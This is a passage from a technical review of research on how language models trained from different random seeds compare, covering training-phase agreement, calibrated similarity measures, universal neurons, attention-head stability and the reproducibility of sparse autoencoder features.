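where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the two models choose the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. If both models spread their answers evenly over four options, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5% of the questions. The early peak probably does not reflect shared knowledge. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the barely trained models all chose the same wrong default answers.

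Van der Wal and colleagues trained linear probes to test the representations for seven properties of text: parts of speech, syntactic dependencies, semantic tags, named entities, coreference (which words refer to the same thing), sentiment and topic. Each probe read a weighted average of all the model's layers and learned the weights during training. A penalty on complex probes made it harder for a probe to succeed on random activations. Probe performance began to improve around step 1,000 and had levelled off for most tasks by step 10,000, except in the smaller models. They concluded that the representations remain similar across seeds.

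These results show only a weak form of similarity. Because each model had its own probe, they show that the same information can be decoded from every replicate, but not that one replicate's probe would work on another. Averaging the layers also hides where in the network the information is. The paper also reports angles between probes, but these compare successive checkpoints of one run, not different seeds.

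The two exceptions were the 410-million-weight models with seeds 3 and 4. Their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size, and only these two runs had sudden spikes in the training loss. Someone who trained only three of the ten models, picked at random, would miss both outliers 47% of the time.

Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for signs of instability in the weights. They summarised each checkpoint with statistics such as the size and spread of its weights, and fitted a model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state too early, never reached the next one, and later fell back to an earlier state. They departed from the usual order long before their benchmark scores dropped. However, the method is of little use as an early warning so far, because reliably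 predicting a run's final accuracy took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

The largest models in the collection have 410 million weights. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team that trained ten copies of a model with 7 billion weights, but that team had not released its checkpoints.

### Four phases of agreement during training

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the same collection to follow agreement between seeds over the course of training. They defined convergence in a context $c$, meaning the text so far, as

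$$\mathrm{conv}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\big[-\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid c)\big)\big],$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are two models of the same size with different seeds. The highest possible value is 0, for identical predictions. They then averaged this over 4,662 tokens of held-out text, using five seeds per size.

Earlier work used correlations between models' predictions, which can be misleading. Two untrained networks both give all tokens nearly equal probability, so their outputs are almost identical, but the correlation is close to zero because the tiny deviations are random. The KL divergence between their outputs is also close to zero, which correctly indicates that the outputs are similar.

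Agreement did not simply grow. It went through four phases:

| Phase | Steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Nearly equal probability for every token |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises steeply | Each token's overall frequency, with little regard to context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls steeply | Predictions that start to depend on context |
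| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | Rises slowly, mainly in larger models | Predictions that make more use of distant context |

The loss fell throughout, even while the models' predictions diverged. This is possible because two models can give the correct token the same probability and still disagree about the other tokens. Suppose the correct next token is A, and both models start with probabilities of 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.4 for C. Later, one model gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both losses have fallen from 1.61 to 0.69, but the KL divergence between the models has risen from 0 to 0.42.

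Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest barely reconverged and finished with about as much agreement as they had before training. The 410-million-weight group included seed 3, one of the two outliers, which may have lowered the group's measured agreement.

Reconvergence began at the same time as a jump in the models' ability to use distant context. Other researchers have linked that ability to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may also stabilise training. The timing is consistent with this, but the learning-rate schedule could also explain it. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, rises during a warm-up period and then declines, and van der Wal and colleagues put the end of the warm-up at around step 2,000. Fehlauer and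 colleagues acknowledge that the warm-up may have affected the early phases.

Agreement differed greatly between common and rare tokens, which the average does not show. During the third phase, agreement levelled off at a fairly high value for frequent tokens but collapsed for infrequent ones. By the end of training, agreement on infrequent tokens was lower than it had been before training. Agreement also ended higher for function words such as "the" and "of" than for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Because function words tend to be frequent, Fehlauer and colleagues ran a regression on all the properties together, and it supported the main results.

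Two checks suggest that the pattern is not specific to this test. Broadly similar phases appeared when the models had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. The last two phases also appeared in a set of BERT models with different seeds, which had no checkpoints early enough to show the first two. These results all concern outputs, however, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that even a very small KL divergence between models' outputs does not guarantee similar representations.

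### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The reconvergence of larger models resembles the convergence predicted by the much broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a common one, even if the networks have different designs and learn from different kinds of data. If a language model and an image model converge in this way, one would expect two replicates to do so as well.

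*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the main evidence. Huh's team ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through vision models and the images' captions through language models. They then measured the overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. The overlap was larger for stronger language models. CKA gave much less support, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes Huh's team as finding only "a very weak trend" with it.

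### Null calibration

Comparisons between models of different sizes have a further problem, because larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies two causes. The first is width. When a layer has many units relative to the number of test inputs, two unrelated sets of activations still have a CKA well above zero. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the expected score when the inputs of one model are randomly re-paired with those of the other:

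$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}{m-1},$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is a layer's effective number of dimensions. If the activations vary equally along 100 directions and not at all along the rest, $r$ is 100. With 1,024 inputs, two layers with $r = 100$ have an expected score of 0.10, and two layers with $r = 500$ have one of 0.49. The expected overlap of ten nearest neighbours is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of width.

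Depth is the other cause, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs and two 32-layer models give 1,024, so deeper models have more chances to produce a high score by luck.

Null calibration corrects for both by measuring how high the score would be if the two models had nothing in common:

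1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and take the maximum. This is the observed score $s$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image is now paired with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers.
3. Recompute the similarity for every pair of layers and take the maximum again. This is one chance score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles, for example 200 times.
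5. Sort the chance scores together with the observed one, and take the value 95% of the way up the list as the threshold $c$.
6. Report $(s-c)/(1-c)$, or zero if $s$ is below $c$.

For example, calibration lowers a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 to 0.20, but lowers a neighbour overlap of 0.14 with a threshold of 0.02 only to 0.12. Perfect similarity remains 1 in both cases.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration weakened the correlation between global similarity measures and the language models' capability. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for nearest-neighbour overlap. The raw figure of 0.86 need not contradict the "very weak trend" that Huh's team reported, since a correlation measures how regular a trend is, not how steep. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed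 no alignment after calibration. These results are the basis for the paper's proposal that models converge on neighbourhoods but not on distances.

Calibration matters less when comparing replicates of a single size, because they have the same width and depth and so roughly the same chance score. It does matter for the claim that replicates of a large model are more alike than those of a small one.

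### Neighbours, distances and the size of the test set

Other papers from 2026 dispute both halves of this proposal. Koepke and colleagues questioned the use of nearest neighbours to compare models. In a set of only 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbours may have little in common with it, and two models can share neighbours simply because no closer images are available. When the researchers enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the set, to 1% of all inputs. The two models therefore agree on broad categories but not on fine detail.

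Overlap stayed much higher between models of the same kind, at 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets for pairs of language models and pairs of vision models. Koepke and colleagues also compared how six language models ranked the distances between descriptions of images from the same category. The rank correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98, even across model families. These results are more relevant to replicates than the comparison of images with text, because replicates learn from the same kind of data.

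In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued that the contrast between local and global agreement confuses two questions, because nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they used a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all inputs, directly or indirectly, with the smallest total length. Their score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common.

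After calibration, tree overlap generally rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its length:

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log d - \log d'|}{t}\right),$$

where $d$ and $d'$ are the two distances, each divided by a typical distance in its own model. A smaller $t$ is stricter. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $t=1$, 0.39 at $t=0.1$ and 0.00007 at $t=0.01$. Average neighbour overlap fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its unweighted value at these settings, and tree overlap fell to 83%, 35% and 6%. Some decline is built into the formula. The more informative result is that the upward trend with model size also flattened. You and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

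The global half of that conclusion is weakly supported. Shi and colleagues pointed out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their tests, such links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so tree overlap is mostly nearest-neighbour overlap. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but no trend with size was established.

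Shi and colleagues also found a weakness in the calibration. The threshold tends to depend on the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose the best CKA is 0.60 for a small model and 0.65 for a large one, and the thresholds are 0.30 and 0.50. The calibrated scores are 0.43 and 0.30, so the order reverses even though the large model's best match is closer. A similar reversal occurred in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, where the correlation between CKA and model size went from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration. When they instead calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested.

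They consider global convergence an open question, and the evidence on both sides is limited. The LLaMA-1 evidence covers only three model sizes. In another model family, normalizing the activations differently turned rising trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap into falling ones.

### Replicates in the same tests

Most of this dispute concerns models with different designs and data, but Shi and colleagues also compared replicates: four pairs of Pythia models with 410 million weights and different seeds. They measured the overlap of ten nearest neighbours on sets of captioned images. As the sets grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the typical overlap fell by about 91% between a vision model and a language model, by about 58% between two vision models, and by about 4% between replicates. The replicates' agreement, whatever its level, therefore extends to finer distinctions than the other pairs'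 agreement does.

A second set of experiments shows that agreement on distances can depend on the training method. Shi and colleagues trained many copies of a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. Each copy had its own starting weights and sample of training data. With plain gradient descent in small steps, none of the 48 pairs they compared at each sample size met the standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. More data did not help, because the differences came from the starting weights. With weight decay, agreement became reliable from 4,096 training examples.

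Networks trained on small photographs were less sensitive. In a layer of nine numbers just before the output, all 96 pairs of runs with weight decay agreed on neighbours and distances after training on 250,000 images. Without weight decay, all 96 pairs still agreed on neighbours, which Shi and colleagues had not predicted.

### Limits of comparing whole layers across seeds

A new seed usually changes several things at once. In the PolyPythias runs, for example, it changes both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. If two runs differ, comparing them cannot show which change was responsible. Separating the effects requires experiments that change one factor while holding another fixed.

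A single score for a whole layer can also hide a difference in one part of it. Suppose two replicates each have a layer with two independent directions. The first has a variance of 9 and is the same in both networks. The second has a variance of 1 and represents a different property in each, with no correlation between the two. Linear CKA is then

$$\frac{9^2}{9^2+1^2} = \frac{81}{82} \approx 0.99.$$

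A probe for the first network's second property would work well in that network, but even a new linear probe trained on the other network would not detect the property.

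## Neurons, attention heads and dictionary features compared one by one

Many interpretability findings concern a single part of a network, such as a neuron that responds to medical text, so researchers look for similar parts in other networks. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that similar parts form in many different models, an idea known as the universality hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, researchers could describe each part once and recognise it in new models, as chemists do with elements in the periodic table.

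### Neurons

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested the hypothesis on five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, trained from different seeds. GPT-2 is an early family of language models. Its neurons are the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks, which can be reordered but not freely rotated.

For each neuron in one model, the search has four steps:

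1. Record the neuron's activations on 100 million tokens of text.
2. Correlate them with the activations of every neuron in another copy, and keep the highest correlation.
3. Mix the other copy's neurons at random within each layer, which approximates a random rotation, and find the highest correlation with any of these mixtures.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 2, and average the difference over the other four copies.

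The average is the neuron's excess correlation. Step 3 is necessary because the medium model has 98,304 neurons, so some will correlate with a given neuron by chance. The step also tests whether single neurons have any special role, because if they had none, random mixtures would match a neuron as well as the best single neuron does.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they conceded that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 neurons (1.3%) exceeded it. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. A neuron with a close counterpart in one copy usually had one in the other three too, and the best matches tended to be at a similar depth.

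Universal neurons also stand out because they are inactive on most tokens but occasionally respond very strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that represents a single feature. Some respond to words that begin with a particular letter, one to the token after a comma, and one to medical text. Another lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are often years.

The activations of other neurons roughly follow a bell curve, as a sum of many unrelated signals would. The copies may share the information in these neurons but divide it among neurons differently, like the image classifiers studied by Li, Yosinski and colleagues.

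Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000. They compared models pair by pair instead of averaging over four, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the 4.2% above. More than 80% of the neurons universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in layers 10 and 11 more than 90% were.

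Nandan and colleagues also tested how much the neurons matter by setting their outputs to zero. Doing this to all universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, with by far the largest effect in the first layer. Doing it to all the other neurons, which make up about 94% of the feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 small, changed the predictions very little, which is hard to believe. Zeroing random groups of the same size as the universal group would be a fairer comparison.

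### Attention heads

An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns that token and the earlier ones weights that add up to 1, then passes on the weighted average of their information. The weights form a table with one row and one column per token. Because the rows and columns stand for tokens, not units, researchers can compare two models' tables without aligning anything first.

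Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this for 26 model designs. They trained 50 copies of each of the 24 smaller designs, which had 2, 4 or 8 layers, and five copies of each of two 12-layer designs, 1,210 models in all. The largest had 124 million weights. Their stability score for a head $h$ is

$$S(h) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\;\max_{h'}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A_h(p),\,A_{h'}(p)\big),$$

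where $A_h(p)$ is the head's table of weights for prompt $p$, written out as one long vector. The inner sum averages the cosine similarity over a set $P$ of 100 prompts. The maximum picks the most similar head $h'$ in the same layer of copy $n$, and the outer sum averages over the other $N-1$ copies.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an 8-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average score was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the most and least stable layers grew with the number of layers. Allowing a head to match heads in other layers raised the scores only slightly, so little of the instability came from similar heads appearing in different layers.

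Unrelated heads score above zero, so a score of 0.70 does not mean 70% agreement. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it the same row of weights. Suppose one head always attends to the current token and another always to the first. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, their tables agree only in the first row, and the cosine is $1/n$, which is 0.2 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts, but some of the fall may come from the shared first row.

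Heads in early and late layers resemble other heads in their own layer, while those in the middle layers are more distinctive. A head that resembles its neighbours is easy to match well with one in another copy of the model, even if no head there performs the same function. The dip in match quality in the middle layers may therefore partly reflect how specialised the heads are.

Bali and colleagues also removed heads one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. In deeper layers, the heads whose removal did the most damage tended to be less stable, but the correlations within layers were small and noisy, so the evidence is weak. If the pattern is real, the heads most worth explaining would be the hardest to find again in a replicate.

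Weight decay had a much clearer effect. Bali and colleagues trained each design with Adam, a standard training method, and again with AdamW, which adds weight decay. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without feed-forward blocks, and it left prediction quality almost unchanged. They tried weight decay because layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. Weight decay had a similar effect in the linear autoencoders of Shi and colleagues.

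The residual stream scored higher than the heads that write to it, but Bali and colleagues measured the stream with CKA rather than their stability score, so the two results are not on the same scale. The stream's high score fits the high layer-wide similarity that other researchers have reported. It does not show that the heads' differences cancel out when their outputs are added to the stream.

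### One algorithm in several versions

Two networks can use the same method and still lack matching parts, as a small task shows. In addition modulo 7, the answer is the remainder when the sum is divided by 7, so 5 + 4 gives 2. One way to compute it is to place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi k a/7$, where $k$ is 1, 2 or 3. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles, then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

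$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{7}\right).$$

The correct answer scores 1 and any other answer scores at most 0.62, whichever $k$ the network uses. For 5 + 4, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 3 if $k=1$, 5 and 6 if $k=2$, and 0 and 4 if $k=3$.

A network with $k=1$ and one with $k=2$ thus follow the same recipe and always agree on the best answer. But if each represents the seven numbers by their positions on its circle, linear CKA between the two representations is 0, and no linear map turns one into the other. A researcher who searched the second network for the first one's circle would find no trace of it, but would find a circle by searching for one at any $k$.

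Trained networks seem to vary in such ways. Gurnee and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda as giving "mixed evidence" for universality. That study examined networks that learn group operations, a class of tasks that includes modular addition. Gurnee and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Zhong and colleagues that found several algorithms for the same task.

### Dictionaries with a seed of their own

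Unlike neurons and attention heads, the features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) come from a separate training run, with its own seed, on the activations of a finished model. Two SAEs may therefore learn different features even if they are trained on activations from the same network.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how large this effect is. They trained pairs of SAEs on one fixed model, with the same data in the same order and only the SAE's starting weights changed. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines the inputs it responds to, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when active. The order of the features is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up:

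1. Compute the cosine between every decoder direction in one SAE and every decoder direction in the other.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine, using a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm.
3. Do the same for the encoder directions.
4. Count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

Pairing the most similar features first does not always give the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65. Paulo and Belrose found that the two approaches rarely gave different results.

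A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost perpendicular, with typical cosines of a few hundredths, so chance alone would hardly ever produce a match. The threshold also falls between two clusters in the data, one of closely matched features and one of "orphans" whose closest match is distant. But it is a loose standard, because at 0.7 only about half of a direction's squared length lies along its match.

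Paulo and Belrose found that two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many orphans have a clear meaning. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with an alignment of only 0.10, responds to fragments of words. An interpretable feature may therefore be missing from another dictionary of the same model. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

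Shared seeds can hide this problem. The developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it had started from the same seed. An earlier study had matched features between neighbouring layers of these models, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed helped.

### Which features recur

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each feature reappears. They counted a feature as present in another SAE if any of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. This test is easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's, which also required the encoder directions to match. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable,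 meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

When Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features from the SAE's output, the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions became much worse. Removing four times as many unstable features had only a small effect. Unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable features.

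Automatic descriptions contained the word "substring" for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. Unstable features thus mostly respond to particular spellings or punctuation, while stable ones more often concern grammar or meaning.

Unstable features rarely recurred individually, but their decoder directions tended to occupy the same region of activation space in every SAE. For example, suppose one dictionary covers a plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can produce every point in the plane by adding nonnegative amounts of two of its directions. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so no feature passes the threshold.

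Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with known features. Eighty features pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared across seeds only about 25% of the time.

In GPT-2, however, the common region is much larger than a plane. Its effective number of dimensions is about 60% of the layer's width, compared with 80% for the stable features, so knowing that an unstable feature lies in this region narrows down its direction only a little. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the mechanism need not explain every unstable feature.

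Hardly any features were stable in SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Some features still received convincing automatic descriptions. A plausible description is therefore poor evidence that a feature belongs to the model, and it is useful to also check whether the feature reappears under a new seed.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, found a similar divide with a different method. They weighted each feature by its energy, meaning its average squared activation, and let that weight be split among several matching features in the other SAE. In models of up to about 160 million parameters, the weakest features, which together held 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the total mismatch between seeds, while the strongest, which held 50%, accounted for only 16% to 29%.

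Spreading the weight also reveals partial matches. Both SAEs in one pair had a feature for the words "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99% of the first feature's weight went to the second, but this covered only 55% of the second feature's weight. Under one-to-one matching, the pair would have counted as either a match or a failure.

### Dictionary size, training and regularization

Agreement depends strongly on how the SAE is built. On the same model, Paulo and Belrose found that a smaller share of features matched when the dictionary was larger or when more features could be active at once, and a larger share matched after longer training. The rule that keeps most features inactive also matters. An older design applies a ReLU and penalises the sum of the activations, while the newer TopK design keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each token. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs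 on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features:

| Design | Average active features | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several values of $k$ at once) | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
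| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU design is by far the most stable but reconstructs activations least accurately. A more stable design doesn't always reconstruct worse, though. JumpReLU explains as much variance as TopK with 80 active features but has only a third as many unstable features.

More training data makes SAE features more consistent, but only up to a point. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training of their TopK SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well as the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of the features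 matched under a strict criterion, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. Even 29% may be close to the most that can be expected, since Paulo and Belrose found agreement of only 30% to 42% between SAEs trained on equal amounts of data.

Ghosh and colleagues proved that two such SAEs must converge on the same features as the data grow, provided that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique apart from the order of the features. The uniqueness condition is the doubtful one, because it fails if the two sets of directions in the plane reconstruct the data equally well with equally few active features. The two SAEs could then learn different sets however much data they were trained on.

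Another remedy is to penalise large weights in the SAE. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added such a penalty to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among features that survived training, the share that strictly matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The success rate of steering with a feature also rose, from 6.3% to 13.0% of trials.

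Much of this gain may come from having fewer features. Only 1,699 of the 16,384 features survived at the setting used for the steering tests. The number of shared features rose from about 330 (2% of the full dictionary) to about 600 (35% of the surviving features), a much smaller increase than the rise in percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would learn similar features, but they did not train one.

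As dictionaries get larger, the number of shared features can grow even while the percentage shared falls. In Paulo and Belrose's results, the shared features make up 42% of the smaller dictionary, or about 14,000 features, and 30% of the larger one, or about 39,000. This is not a clean comparison, because the two dictionaries describe different models.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a model's representations are built from a fixed set of basic features, and that a small dictionary finds the most common ones while a larger dictionary keeps these and adds rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their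 directions.

These figures are surprisingly high, given how much Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries differed. But Peng and colleagues varied the size and the data, and did not test the effect of the seed separately. They also compared decoder directions without requiring the encoder directions to match. Their theory does fit the finding that rarely active features are the least likely to recur under a new seed.

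Gerasimov and colleagues built a more reproducible dictionary by combining several. They pooled the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and briefly trained the result. The combined dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but making it requires training several SAEs first.

### Whether matched features have the same effect

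Two features can point in the same direction and still respond to different inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that similarity of direction and similarity of activation are independent, so a pair can have a perfect score on one and zero on the other. For example, two features might add the same direction, one in French text and the other in German text. Their decoder cosine would be 1, but removing the first would affect the model only on French text, and removing the second would affect it only on German text.

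Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the effects directly on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. He trained five SAEs in each of three settings and paired their features by decoder direction. For each pair, he removed one feature from the model's activations, recorded the change in the model's output, and then did the same for its partner. If the two changes are $\delta$ and $\delta'$, the error is

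$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2},$$

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, so that the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first effect.

In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the pairing. Li then looked at pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7, which is roughly Paulo and Belrose's standard. Every pair that passed was in this group, and 59%, 79% and 89% of the group passed in the three settings.

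A short calculation shows why 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose. At the layer where the SAE is attached, the error between two features' contributions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how well the activations coincide across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall sizes. If two features are always active together and equally strongly, $r$ and $\rho$ are both 1. With $c = 0.7$, the error is then 0.6, more than twice the limit. Even with the most favourable $r$, the product $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87 to pass. This error predicted the result of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, and it is much cheaper to compute because the later layers need not run.

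Li's results also limit what one can conclude from shared subspaces. If the second SAE has only divided up an unstable feature differently, a combination of its features might reproduce the original. Li therefore fitted a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE to each feature in the first. In each setting, between 544 and 2,048 pairs failed the 0.7 standard, and the weighted sum passed it for at most 11 of them. Two dictionaries may cover the same directions and still not be interchangeable, because a combination must also be active on the right inputs and in the right amounts. However, Li studied image models, while Gerasimov and colleagues studied language models.

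### What a failed match can mean

When a neuron, attention head or dictionary feature has no counterpart in another network, the networks may really differ, or the comparison may have used the wrong unit, as in the search for one particular circle in modular addition. A dictionary feature may also lack a counterpart because the SAEs happened to divide up the activations differently. Training only one SAE on each model is not enough to distinguish this from a difference between the models.

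Training several SAEs on each model makes it possible to distinguish differences between SAEs from differences between models. *PhysSAE* (2026) did this for small networks that solve physics equations, training three SAEs on each network. Features from different SAEs of the same network matched poorly, with an average cosine of about 0.35, but the paper's measure of causal localisation was stable across networks trained with different seeds. The poor matches therefore reflected the SAEs and were not evidence that the networks worked differently.

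How much a failed match should count depends on the feature's reappearance rate. Suppose a feature appears in 95% of the SAEs trained on one model, and a researcher trains three SAEs on a replicate and finds it in none of them. If the replicate represented the feature just as reliably, the probability of three independent failures would be $0.05^3$, or about 1 in 8,000. For a feature that appears in only half of the first model's SAEs, the probability would be 1 in 8, so the failures would be weak evidence of a difference.

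This calculation requires a way to recognise the feature in the replicate. Decoder cosines are useless for this unless the researcher first aligns the two activation spaces. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead paired features from different models by how strongly their activations correlate on the same text. They then compared the arrangement of the paired decoder directions using measures that ignore rotation. The arrangements were more alike than with random pairings, which suggests that models can share relations between features even where their coordinates differ. But Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, and kept only those whose most activating tokens overlapped. Their result therefore describes only features with a plausible partner and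 doesn't show how many features lacked one.

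## Experiments that separate starting weights from random data order

To find out whether replicates differ because of their starting weights or their data order, experimenters keep one fixed and vary the other. They can also train two runs identically up to a chosen step and then give them different data orders. A third method is to copy a network, change one copy slightly, and train both on identical batches.

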